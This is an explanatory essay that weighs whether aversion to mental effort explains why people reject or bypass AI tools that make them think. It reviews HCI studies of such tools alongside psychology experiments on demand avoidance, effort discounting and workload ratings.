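# Does aversion to mental effort explain why people reject AI tools that make them think?

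## What these tools ask of users, and what the effort explanation claims

AI chatbots normally answer as soon as a user asks. A judgment-preserving AI tool has an interface that makes the user form or check a judgment instead of only receiving an answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested one of the simplest such tools, a prototype called User Echo, with 24 people. After typing a request, say for arguments about government spending on space, the user has to write a tentative answer before the model responds with feedback on the draft and some further ideas. For comparison, the same people also used a conventional ChatGPT interface, which answered immediately.

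Participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words. With User Echo, one of six prototypes in the study, they reported a heavier workload and took longer than with ChatGPT, but they also felt that the paragraph was more their own. The same was true of the other five prototypes. On average, writing with any of the six took longer than writing without AI, although people mostly use this kind of tool to save time.

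Users often rate tools like this poorly, switch them off or follow the steps without much thought. The usual explanation is that thinking takes effort and people avoid effort. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, put this bluntly in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM. He thought doctors and judges might tolerate some friction, but that in consumer and routine use people "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", however much those demands improve their decisions. He could well be right, but the claim is vague about what counts as abandoning a system and which demands are cognitive.

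### The kinds of tool

Chen and Gero collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers on human-computer interaction, not all of them about AI, and found that most made the user contribute something, restricted access to content, or changed the form of the output.

Answer-first tools, such as User Echo, hold back the AI's answer until the user has committed to one. Gated tools, such as ArtBot and Privy, the two systems in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), give further help only after the user has contributed some thoughts. Minimum-input tools reject short requests. Chen and Gero's Think Multiplier required at least 20 words and returned about half as many as it received. Socratic tools reply with questions. Limited-output tools supply a fragment, perhaps one sentence per turn, and leave the user to assemble the rest. Access-restricting tools make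 the answer awkward to read. Hold Reveal, for example, blurred the text unless the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard. Reason-asking tools, which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes, have users say why they accept or reject a suggestion, or why it might be wrong. Other tools let the user choose, as with the switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question" in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop.

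Several of these tools are forms of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a habitual response and makes the person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are the standard examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice with three designs. Users decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, or had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The designs aimed to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. The remedy is verification, which means checking whether the answer is right before accepting it. Buçinca and colleagues argued that putting an explanation next to each suggestion, which designers had hoped would get people to verify, was not enough, because evaluating every explanation takes a lot of mental effort and people are averse to it. They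 suggested that users instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and go by that.

Not every tool on this list requires thought, though. Hold Reveal requires only a physical action with the fingers, so we learn very little about people's attitude to thinking when they reject it.

### Four outcomes that go by the name of rejection

One form of rejection is that people never adopt the tool. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tracks the use of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online learning service Khan Academy, in a two-year school experiment. Although 96 percent of students tried it, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had already told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

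People may also start using the tool and then switch it off or go elsewhere, usually to a direct-answer option, meaning any available way of getting the AI's answer without the required thinking. In the programming experiment of *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 20 of 132 students used another chatbot while they had an AI teaching assistant available. The rate was highest in one of the groups whose assistant taught by Socratic questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students can also avoid the thinking while still using the tool. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports on 500 conversations between students and AI tools, coded with GPT-5. Students ignored the tool's guidance at a rate of 49.0 percent, reworded their question to avoid it at 20.8 percent, and asked outright for the answer at 18.3 percent. All of this is bypass, which means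 using what the tool produces while avoiding the thinking it requires.

In perfunctory compliance, the user completes the required step with too little thought to affect the judgment. Think Multiplier had a check against padding, but one of Chen and Gero's participants got around it by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests. Another made up the length by pasting the model's earlier text back in. A usage log would record both as active users. The Khanmigo students are harder to classify, because their messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and a bare answer can follow a good deal of thought or none.

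Finally, people may use the tool properly and still dislike it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs that most reduced overreliance got the worst ratings, so a designer who looked only at ratings would have dropped them.

People can also rate a tool well and then choose not to use it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) gave students at Göttingen either a lecture script, a worked example as a PDF, or the same worked example delivered by a chatbot that could answer questions. Students rated the chatbot version as more usable than the script. When a later homework assignment left 46 students free to choose, between 62 and 71 percent of each group reported using only the PDF, and at most 8 percent reported using only the chatbot. Both versions contained the same questions asking students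 to explain a step in their own words, but the PDF showed the whole solution at once, so students could read past the questions. Effort aversion would explain the choice, but so would a dislike of chatbots or a suspicion that they get physics wrong.

### Effort is not difficulty, time or error

People use the word "effort" for almost anything that makes a task unpleasant, which causes much of the confusion here. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) defines effort as the intensity of the work a person puts in to meet a goal. Mental effort is the part that consists of deliberate mental work. Difficulty is a property of the task, seen mainly in how easily people get it wrong. Someone who knows algebra can fail an easy problem because they didn't try.

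Effort usually rises with difficulty, but when the reward is too small or the task too hard, people give up. Effort can also be high when difficulty is low, such as when people have to keep their attention on a dull task. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, point to cases where difficulty is high and effort isn't, such as making out a blurred image: people may well get it wrong, but trying harder won't help much. They add that the effort people feel doesn't simply reflect what a task objectively demands, since both ratings and choices shift with the context.

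*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) stresses that time is distinct from effort, although researchers often use time as a stand-in for it. Spending thirty seconds waiting for an AI to respond takes less effort than spending the same time drafting an answer.

Chen and Gero asked users about mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration separately. All six prototypes raised mental demand. Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, which hid the reply again every 15 seconds, also raised physical demand a great deal, while User Echo did not raise it significantly. Frustration did not simply follow the amount of thinking. It rose least with User Echo, which made people compose an answer from scratch, and most with Think Multiplier, followed closely by Timer Lockout. People were often annoyed that Think Multiplier gave them too little in return for their effort.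 One participant complained of having to supply 100 words to get 50 back. Timer Lockout annoyed people because it wasted time.

### Where the idea comes from

Otto and colleagues trace the "law of least effort" back more than a century. Its best-known early form in psychology is the law of less work, which the American behaviourist Clark Hull set out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). It holds that when two options offer similar rewards, an organism learns to avoid the one that takes more work. A rat, for example, learns to avoid the harder arm of a maze. Solomon (1948), reviewing the research on effort, wrote that nobody had given the subject as much attention as Hull. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) observed in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* that the evidence for the law came almost entirely from physical effort, and that researchers had often just assumed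 it held for thinking as well.

Others reached similar conclusions. The linguist George Zipf explained the frequencies of words by a principle of least effort and, as *Zipf's law revisited* notes, went on to apply it to economics and the populations of cities. A principle that broad can't explain much about why a student closes a tutoring window. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for stopping at an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. His point was mainly that people cannot examine every option, even if they enjoy doing so. Survey researchers later borrowed the word for respondents who answer without much thought.

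The phrase used most often in this connection is "cognitive miser", from the 1984 textbook *Social Cognition* by the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor. The miser saves scarce processing capacity by taking shortcuts, such as judging a stranger by a stereotype. People now use the phrase to mean that we dislike thinking, but it originally described only our limited capacity. Fiske and Taylor (2020) recall in *Social Cognition evolves* that the early approach deliberately left out motivation to see how far purely cognitive explanations could go.

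Fiske and Taylor later decided that leaving motivation out of their "cognitive miser" had been a limitation. They replaced it with the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts or thinks hard depending on the goal. In their example, most customers form only a quick impression of a cashier, because that is good enough for paying. If the cashier turns out to be the friend of a friend, they think about the person more carefully. Fiske and Taylor had therefore moved to something close to a cost-benefit view long before anyone used "cognitive miser" to explain why people reject AI tools.

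### The explanation in testable form

If two versions of a tool are equally accurate, take equally long to use and are equally trusted, but one requires more thought, the effort explanation predicts that people will use that version less. It also predicts that they will return to it if the designer makes the thinking easier or increases its reward.

The effort explanation differs from others in its prediction about when people will return to a tool. A drop in use alone fits almost any complaint, such as that the questions were patronising or the tool was worse. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 57.3 percent of cybersecurity students stopped using an AI tutor or cut back during the semester. But a majority also rated the tutor worse than human teaching assistants on every dimension measured, which might be enough to explain the drop. People will put up with nearly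 anything if they are paid enough, including a pointless wait, so a bonus that restores use does not prove that thinking was the problem. Better evidence would come from a change that reduces the thinking required without affecting the time taken or the quality of the answer.

The effort explanation can also be circular. Westbrook and Braver (2015), in *Cognitive effort*, noted that the field had no unifying operational definition of cognitive effort, and proposed to study it through the decisions people make about it. Those decisions are a sensible measure of how averse people are to mental effort. But if the only evidence that a tool takes effort is that people avoid it, then effort doesn't explain why they avoid it. Experimenters have to establish how much thought the tool requires independently of whether people avoid it.

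A rival explanation is that the tools offer the wrong thing. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) argues that students bypass guidance that doesn't match their immediate goal, so someone who has been stuck for hours and needs an answer will skip a guiding question. One of Chen and Gero's participants already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, but got more questions. An easier question would have helped if the obstacle was effort, but would have been just as useless if the obstacle was the mismatch. The two explanations overlap, because thinking that doesn't serve the user's goal also brings little reward for the effort, and it would be hard to tell them apart with an experiment that varies only how much thought a tool requires.

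The effort explanation doesn't depend on the much stronger claim that people are lazy by nature. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that effort is costly, but they also give many cases where it adds value. People prize furniture they assembled themselves, for example, and mountaineers like mountains because they are hard to climb. People also differ in how much they enjoy and seek effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition and measure by questionnaire. Those who score high will sometimes choose the more demanding task. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, suggest that moderate friction makes work more meaningful while too much overwhelms. Even saving effort can be reasonable. In the film-choosing experiment of *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people put in little effort when all the films were attractive, and more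 when the options were poorer and finding the good one mattered.

Students say they want to think. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0 percent of 330 students wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and over half wrote, in answer to open-ended questions, that it should never do so. This is hard to reconcile with the conversations in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, where students so often ignored the guidance. They were different students, and it is easier to say in a survey that you want to think than to do it. But the conversations also show individual students changing over the term, from exploring the material in ordinary weeks to extracting answers around assessments. If the cause were a fixed laziness, they would have extracted answers all along. A change in the effort and rewards of thinking would explain the shift, but so would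 a shortage of time.

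## Measuring whether people avoid mental demand when free to choose

Kool and colleagues devised the demand selection task in 2010 to separate saving effort from saving time. In the task, people choose between options that differ in how much thinking they take and in very little else. Psychologists have since used it, with many variations, to test for demand avoidance, which means choosing the less mentally demanding of two options more often than chance.

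### How the task works

In the original version, a person sees two face-down decks of cards on a screen, one orange and one green, and presses a key to choose one. The card turns over to show a digit. If the digit is blue, the person says whether it is smaller than five, and if it is purple, whether it is even. The person makes 500 choices in all.

Both judgments are easy, and both decks require both of them. The decks differ in how often the colour changes. In one, the digit has the same colour as the previous digit 90 percent of the time, so the person can keep applying the same rule. In the other, that happens only 10 percent of the time, so the person usually has to switch rules. Switching takes deliberate control and slows people down. The experimenters don't tell participants about this difference, only that they can move between the decks as they please and favour one if they come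 to prefer it.

The score is the share of choices going to the deck with less switching. Someone who doesn't care, or hasn't noticed a difference, should score about 50 percent. The 43 participants averaged 68 percent, and 36 of them chose the deck with less switching more than half the time.

### Errors, time and other reasons to prefer the easy deck

This preference could still have little to do with effort. People make more mistakes and take longer when they switch rules, so they might choose the easy deck to avoid errors or to finish sooner. Kool and colleagues devoted much of their six experiments to ruling out such explanations.

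The researchers told participants in the first experiment that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so that no one would choose the easy deck to finish sooner. Errors were rare on both decks (1.7 percent on the easy one and 2.6 percent on the hard one). Fourteen people made more errors on the easy deck but still chose it 80 percent of the time, whereas they should have preferred the hard deck if they were avoiding errors.

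The second experiment replaced the digits with letters. Participants had to apply a rule that changed either once or five times in a block of six trials, and they chose the option with fewer changes 64 percent of the time. They showed no preference in the first five minutes, but a clear one by the third five-minute run. Mistakes had little effect on whether they switched options. They repeated their last choice 73 percent of the time after a perfect block and 72 percent after a block with an error.

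A few people in these two experiments seemed to prefer the harder option. Kool and colleagues suspected that they liked one colour or one side of the screen, as rats in early maze studies had. So in the third experiment, 37 people in two groups worked through eight different pairs of coloured patches in changing positions. The groups chose the easier option an average of 67 and 61 percent of the time, and the strong preferences for the harder option disappeared. In the fourth experiment, 16 people checked two-digit subtractions, some of which required carrying. They chose the problems without carrying 73 percent of the time, and nobody reliably preferred the problems with carrying.

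The hard option was still slower on each trial in all of these experiments, and people may dislike slow progress even when the session has a fixed length. The sixth experiment used a game to separate speed from ease. Players won by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares, usually four squares at a time. A changing colour determined which key added pieces, so a player who switched goals had to reverse the rule. Occasionally the number of filled squares changed suddenly, so a player who was filling the board might find it almost empty and quicker to clear. Players stayed with the slower goal in 43 percent of such cases. At the start of a game, when they had no rule to reverse, they picked the slower goal only 34 percent of the time. Most players had to finish a fixed number of games, so they were prolonging their session to avoid a switch. This is the paper's best evidence that people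 weren't just trying to save time.

In a second version of the game, Kool and colleagues paid new participants 1 or 10 cents for each completed game, and the difference between the two figures almost vanished (32 versus 30 percent). Money shouldn't have mattered so much if players had stuck to their goal only because their fingers were used to the rule. But ten cents worked no better than one, and the unpaid players came from the earlier experiment, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

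### What an average of 65 percent says about one person

These experiments used small samples, mostly from one university. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, ran a shortened version online with 811 American adults, who each made 300 choices across four pairs of patches. They chose the low-demand option 65 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Accuracy was 95 percent on the low-demand option and 93 percent on the high-demand one.

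The sample is large enough to leave no serious doubt that the group preferred less switching, but it is much harder to draw conclusions about any one person. Someone one standard deviation below the average chose the easy option 47 percent of the time, which is close to indifference. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of participants would have chosen the hard option more often than the easy one. Even the average participant chose the hard option on about one trial in three, with nothing to gain from it. Kool and colleagues had seen the same thing and suggested that people might want variety or might have understood the instructions to mean they should use both decks.

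Some of this spread probably reflects real differences in how much people dislike mental effort, because participants in the experiments with eight pairs tended to show a similar degree of preference from one pair to the next. But Patzelt and colleagues point out that participants have to discover for themselves which option is easier, so a low score can also mean slow learning. The score also doesn't measure how large a reward would change someone's choice, whereas studies of effort discounting do. People's results on different measures of effort aversion often agree only weakly.

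Inability is unlikely to explain why people avoid the harder option, since the accuracy figures show that nearly everyone could do it. Patzelt and colleagues also found that people with higher IQ scores avoided demand more (a correlation of 0.21). If inability were the cause, they should have avoided it less. The correlation accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in choices, and it doesn't show that more intelligent people are lazier. They may just work out sooner which patch is easier. Careless participants could also produce the correlation, because people who click through both tasks would score low on the IQ test and choose the easier patch about half the time. Under either explanation, the result doesn't support the idea that people avoid demand because they can't cope with it.

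The fifth experiment by Kool and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They first measured how much switching slowed each of 19 people down, and those it slowed more tended to avoid it more later (a correlation of 0.54). But the participants' error rates in that first test didn't predict their choices, and someone who switches slowly can still do it correctly and find it a strain. A designer who sees users of an AI tool skipping a reasoning step might wrongly conclude that it is too difficult for them and simplify a question they could have answered.

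### Whether people have to notice the difference

Twelve of the 43 people in the original experiment said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it. They still chose the easy deck 71 percent of the time. Kool and colleagues took this as evidence that demand avoidance doesn't depend on awareness. The result also made it less likely that participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted and gone along with it. But twelve is a very small group, and only eight of them chose mostly from the easy deck.

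Later results make awareness look more important. In *Cue Awareness in Avoiding Effortful Control*, Dunn, Gaspar and Risko narrowed the gap between the decks, so that one required a switch 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Their 199 students tried each deck for 50 trials and then made 50 free choices, with the instruction to pick whichever deck they thought took less effort. The students who had only that instruction picked the low-switching deck 52 percent of the time. Since they were trying to pick the easier deck, they evidently couldn't tell which one it was, and their score is very little evidence of whether they mind mental demand.

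Dunn and colleagues had promised the other half of the students two dollars for correctly answering a question about the task, hoping they would watch it more closely. These students chose the low-switching deck 63 percent of the time, but the difference between the groups was inconclusive. So was the effect of the bonus on whether students could say which deck switched more (71 against 62 percent). Across the whole sample, students who were aware of the difference appeared more likely to avoid the demanding deck. Dunn and colleagues also describe three experiments by Desender and colleagues (2017), who used subliminal images to make one option harder. Only the participants who became aware of the difference avoided the harder option, although the others performed just as well.

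People probably avoid demand mainly when they notice it, and the twelve participants in the original experiment were probably either exceptions or more aware of it than they reported. The demand of a judgment-preserving AI tool is much easier to notice, because users are unlikely to miss a text box where they are asked for a reason. The standard task might therefore underestimate how often people would avoid such a tool.

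In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, Zhang and Leber (2024) let participants choose between two named tasks. Both involved finding a digit among red and blue squares. In the first, they were told which colour to search. In the second, they were told to search the larger or the smaller group, so they had to work out which colour had more squares. Participants chose the first task 87 percent of the time. That task was also quicker and produced fewer errors, so in another experiment Zhang and Leber showed the coloured squares for one second before the digits appeared. This removed the difference in accuracy and cut the difference in time to about a quarter of a second, and participants still chose the easier task 75 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than the usual 65 percent, but the tasks also differed from the usual ones, so it isn't clear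 how much naming them contributed.

### When the options are close

Randez and Hélie (2024), in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, object that the standard task gives everyone the same two options. Someone who finds both easy faces a different choice from someone who can barely manage the harder one. So they set the difficulty for each student according to how many answers the student got right.

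In the first experiment, students judged whether two crossed lines were the same length. They got about 94 percent right on the easy version and 84 percent on the hard one. When they could choose freely between the two versions 18 times, 26 of the 38 students showed no clear preference, nine avoided the harder version and three sought it out. In the second experiment, students pressed a key at the moment a moving square reached its target, and 30 of 38 showed no clear preference. Preferences were more divided in the third experiment, in which students reproduced a sequence from memory. Of 40 students, 14 avoided the harder version, nine sought it out and 17 showed no clear preference.

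Randez and Hélie conclude that people are indifferent when the options are close, and that some people find effort attractive where others find it aversive. The first conclusion is plausible, but their category of "indifferent" is broad. A student counted as avoiding demand only if they chose the harder version at most four times out of 18. Someone who chose the easier version 13 times, or 72 percent of the time, therefore counted as indifferent, as would the average participant in Patzelt and colleagues' study. The options in the second experiment also weren't especially close. Students got 80 percent right on one and 57 percent on the other, almost as large a gap as in the third experiment. The experiments differed more clearly in how students rated the effort. All 40 students in the third rated the harder version as more effortful, compared with 29 of 38 in each of the others. People may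 need to feel a difference in effort before they form a preference about it, much as Dunn and colleagues' results suggest.

Some students sought out the harder version, whereas Kool and colleagues had found nobody with a strong preference for the harder option once they varied the patches. Randez and Hélie called the two versions "White" and "Black" and kept the names fixed throughout, so a few of these students may have chosen the harder version because they liked its name. But Randez and Hélie also reminded students of their last score before each block, and some people will take on a harder task if they have a score to beat.

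### Harder decisions and easier ones

Few people outside a laboratory have to choose between card decks that differ in how often the colour changes. da Silva Castanheira and Otto (2026), in *Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk*, tested whether people also avoid difficult decisions. They constructed pairs of gambles that were either easy to compare, because one gamble was clearly better, or hard to compare. In one hard pair, the first gamble offered an 84 percent chance of $355 and a 16 percent chance of $250, and the second offered a 35 percent chance of $611 and a 65 percent chance of $192. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the expected values of these two gambles were $338.20 and $338.65.

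In a first experiment, 33 people rated the hard pairs as more mentally demanding than the easy pairs (3.9 versus 2.1 on a seven-point scale). These ratings show that the hard pairs were more demanding without using avoidance as evidence. In a second experiment, new participants learned that one abstract picture led to hard pairs and another to easy pairs, and then chose freely between the pictures 100 times. The typical participant chose the picture that led to hard pairs 27 percent of the time.

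That is stronger avoidance than in most of the card experiments, but it has more than one possible cause. When two gambles are worth almost the same, thinking hard about them gains almost nothing. People in the first experiment picked the better gamble in only 47 percent of the hard pairs, no better than chance, and felt less confident about their choices. They might have avoided the hard pairs because effort seemed futile, or because they disliked being unsure. da Silva Castanheira and Otto looked separately at the 22 participants who did better than chance on the hard pairs, and they still chose the hard pairs only 36 percent of the time. So inability to find the better gamble can't be the whole explanation, but the small payoff and the uncertainty remain possible causes.

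A third experiment tracked participants' eyes. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, but participants' pupils widened less in response to the hard pairs. Participants also looked back and forth between the gambles slightly less often. This suggests that they were partly giving up, but they took longer over these choices, which doesn't fit well with giving up.

The film-choosing study, *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, tested what people do with the effort they save when a decision becomes easier. Participants rated film posters and then chose from sets of 6 to 24. In the first experiment, with 17 people, the easy sets contained only films the participant had rated highly. With these sets, participants decided in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.4 and looked at 69 percent of the posters instead of 81 percent, but the films they picked fell further short of the best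 one available. In the second experiment, 28 people had already bookmarked their favourites, which made the final choice faster (5.5 seconds against 6.3) but no better. In both experiments, people enjoyed the easier choice more and were more satisfied with it, yet felt less confident and more regretful.

The researchers concluded that people conserve the effort they save instead of using it to choose better. This suggests that users may not spend the time an AI tool saves them on checking its answer. But the drop in quality in the first experiment may be partly arithmetic, because the ratings in the attractive sets were more spread out and a careless pick could fall further below the best film. The second experiment matched the ratings, and quality didn't change. People who had already sorted through the films had less reason to look at them all again, so it was reasonable to spend less time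 choosing an equally good film. The study also measured how much effort people put into a task they had been given, not whether they would choose an easy task over a hard one, so its results are more relevant to perfunctory compliance than to switching a tool off.

### What the laboratory task leaves out

Demand avoidance in the laboratory has ecological validity if it predicts what people do in ordinary settings. Zhang and Leber came close to testing this, but they compared two laboratory tasks. The same participants also did a search task in which they could look for either a red or a blue target, and the quickest method was to find which colour had fewer squares and search those. People who dislike comparing the two groups of squares should have skipped that step here too. But avoidance in the choice task didn't predict how people searched (correlations of 0.03 and 0.09 in the two experiments).

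This may be because most participants chose the easy task more than 90 percent of the time, which left little variation among them. Among the 37 participants in the second experiment whose choices were less extreme, those who avoided the comparison more also searched less efficiently, but the correlation of −0.32 just missed significance. Zhang and Leber call for larger studies. Until then, it would be rash to use a demand selection score to predict which users will bypass an AI tool.

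Participants in the standard task also earn nothing by choosing the harder deck and learn nothing they will need later. That makes it a good test of whether people prefer less effort when all else is equal, but a student deciding whether to draft an answer before seeing the AI's has a mark and a skill at stake. In the board game, a cent per game was apparently enough to offset the reluctance to switch. Higher stakes could also make the student less willing to write a draft, if they trust the AI's answer more than their own.

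The standard task also leaves out habit. The patches are new to everyone and change every few minutes, whereas people who try a judgment-preserving tool have often spent years getting direct answers from chatbots. They may go back to the old tool without weighing the effort. The demanding option in the task also has no visible label, so people learn how demanding it is only by trying it. A tool that opens with a request for a written reason reveals its demand in advance, so people can reject it based on the effort they expect.

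The deck task's biggest omission is probably a finished answer. Both decks give the participant another digit to judge, and the easy deck only makes the judging a little easier. A direct-answer option gives the user the essay paragraph or the solved problem, which ends the work. People should therefore choose it far more often than they choose the easy deck, even if they mind thinking no more than Patzelt and colleagues' participants did. We therefore can't infer how strong their effort aversion is just from a high rate of choosing direct answers.

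## Putting a price on effort and asking how it feels

Someone who picks the easy deck 70 percent of the time might switch to the harder one for a cent, or only for a dollar. To measure how much money it takes, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, had people trade mental effort for money. Their procedure measures effort discounting, which is how much less a reward is worth to someone because earning it takes effort.

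### Finding the price

Participants first practised a memory task called the N-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the person presses a button to indicate whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. The 1-back is easy because the person only has to compare each letter with the one before. In the 4-back, the person has to keep the last four letters in mind and update them with every new letter. All levels take equally long, so nobody can finish sooner by choosing an easier level.

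Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The offer for the 1-back always started at $1, went up whenever the person chose the harder level, and went down whenever they chose the 1-back. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the previous one. After six choices, Westbrook and colleagues took the resulting offer as the point where the person was indifferent between the two levels.

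Suppose someone dislikes the 4-back enough to take the 1-back whenever it pays more than $1.30. Their six choices would go like this:

| Choice | Pay for the 1-back (cents) | Pay for the 4-back (cents) | Person chooses | Change to the 1-back offer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 4-back | +50 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 | 1-back | −25 |
| 3 | 125 | 200 | 4-back | +12.5 |
| 4 | 137.5 | 200 | 1-back | −6.25 |
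| 5 | 131.25 | 200 | 1-back | −3.125 |
| 6 | 128.125 | 200 | 4-back | +1.5625 |

The final offer is 129.6875 cents, or about $1.30, so this person would give up about 70 cents to avoid the extra effort of the 4-back. The subjective value of the $2 reward is $1.30 divided by $2, or 0.65, which means the reward keeps 65 percent of its worth when the person has to earn it with the harder task.

The price people put on effort can easily include other things, such as the risk of not being paid. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) followed the same steps with payment in euros. Students chose between identifying prime numbers for €2 and doing an easier letter task for less. They were told they would get the money only if they were fast and accurate enough, so someone who expected to fail at prime numbers had a reason to accept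 less for the letter task, even if they didn't mind the effort. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score. That removes the financial risk of failing, though people may still dislike doing badly.

### What people gave up

The first experiment had 25 participants aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88. The younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back at 98 cents on average, so they would have given up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead. The older adults valued it at only 40 cents, so they would have given up $1.60. The value fell as the memory load rose, even after Westbrook and colleagues allowed for accuracy and speed. Older adults did about as well on the 3-back as younger adults did on the 4-back, but they still put a lower value on it.

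The age difference might partly reflect how much people care about a dollar or two. In a second experiment, older adults reported paying less attention to the amounts on offer. Differences in income didn't explain the result, but the researchers accepted that they couldn't rule out differences in how much people cared about the money.

The second experiment, with 33 new participants, also compared rewards of $1 and $5. For the 3-back, the $1 reward lost an average of 40 cents in value and the $5 reward lost $1.93. Both losses were close to 40 percent, so effort evidently doesn't have a fixed price in cents, although older adults discounted the larger reward a little less across all levels. The price of a reasoning step measured with small rewards therefore can't be assumed to hold for a decision about a mortgage.

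People also differed widely, with some always choosing the 1-back and others always choosing the harder level. Those who scored higher on Need for Cognition discounted less, but the scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation.

One weakness of the procedure is that nobody could choose a harder level for the same pay or less. Someone who found the 1-back tedious could show at most that they needed no extra pay to do a harder level. Westbrook and colleagues pointed this out themselves and suggested starting with equal offers.

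### When the easiest level isn't the favourite

Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, with 116 young adults and four levels of the N-back. For each pair of levels, they first asked three times which one the person would rather do for €1. The level chosen at least twice then took the role that the 1-back had in the original. Its pay started at €1 and moved up or down, while the other level paid €2. Each level's value was its average across all the pairs it appeared in.

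The 1-back was the favourite of 61.2 percent of participants, while 34.5 percent preferred one of the harder levels to all the others and 4.3 percent had no favourite. Someone answering the first questions at random would have had about an even chance of ending up without a favourite, so very few participants can have been answering at random. The original procedure would have recorded a cost of zero or more for everyone, including the third who liked a harder level best.

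Zerna and colleagues didn't pay out the sums they offered, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. This matters less for which level participants liked best, because the pay was equal in those questions and participants had been told they would have to repeat a level from one of their choices. Many participants had only mild preferences, whichever level they liked best.

On average, the harder levels were still worth less. The 1-back and 2-back had similar values, and value fell most between the 2-back and the 3-back. When asked what mainly guided their choices, 34.5 percent of participants said avoiding effort, 22.4 percent said seeking a challenge and 11.2 percent said avoiding boredom. Others gave different reasons, such as not wanting to perform poorly when they were being paid. That concern would make a person avoid a difficult task even if they enjoyed thinking.

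Zerna and colleagues had predicted that people with high Need for Cognition scores would value the 1-back less than people with low scores, and the 2-back and 3-back more, but the results didn't support this. A difference appeared at the 4-back, but only in an analysis they hadn't planned. High scorers did report less workload on the 3-back and 4-back, and they found the task less aversive. So they seem to find thinking less of a burden, although the prices they put on it hardly reflected this.

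### Whether effort feels bad

People can avoid effort without finding it unpleasant, for instance because they have something better to do. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at feelings directly by combining 170 studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task. On its effort item, people rate how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, and on its frustration item, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. The studies covered 4,670 people and 358 tasks, from sorting sounds to simulated flying and real surgery.

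Tasks that people rated as more effortful were also rated more frustrating. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of average effort was associated with 0.85 points more frustration (β = 0.85, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). This is a slope, not a correlation, so it doesn't measure how closely the tasks follow the line. The average frustration score was 34.6, so a typical task was not very frustrating.

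David and colleagues tested whether the link between effort and frustration varied with 15 characteristics of the tasks and participants, including education, work experience, feedback and control over how to do the task. Only the continent made a significant difference. Frustration rose with effort less steeply in Asia than in Europe and North America, but it still rose. They also checked whether the link could come from people who give high ratings to everything. Simulations in the *Supplementary information with The unpleasantness of thinking* (2024) produced a slope of only about 0.07, even assuming a correlation of 0.90 between each person's two ratings. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive.

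Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, called that conclusion premature for two reasons. One is that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensively people think. This is a serious problem because people are more likely to fail at difficult tasks, and failing frustrates them. David and colleagues' slope barely changed when they controlled for ten other variables at once, but difficulty wasn't one of them.

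The workload ratings from Westbrook and colleagues suggest that the effort item measures something besides difficulty. Between the 4-back and the 6-back, younger adults became less accurate and rated the task as more mentally demanding, but their effort ratings stayed at about 15.6 out of 21. Frustration didn't rise either, which fits the idea that frustration follows effort. But this was a small group doing a single task, and difficulty, effort and frustration all rose from the 1-back to the 4-back. If they rise together in most tasks, averages across tasks can't show whether people dislike difficulty or effort.

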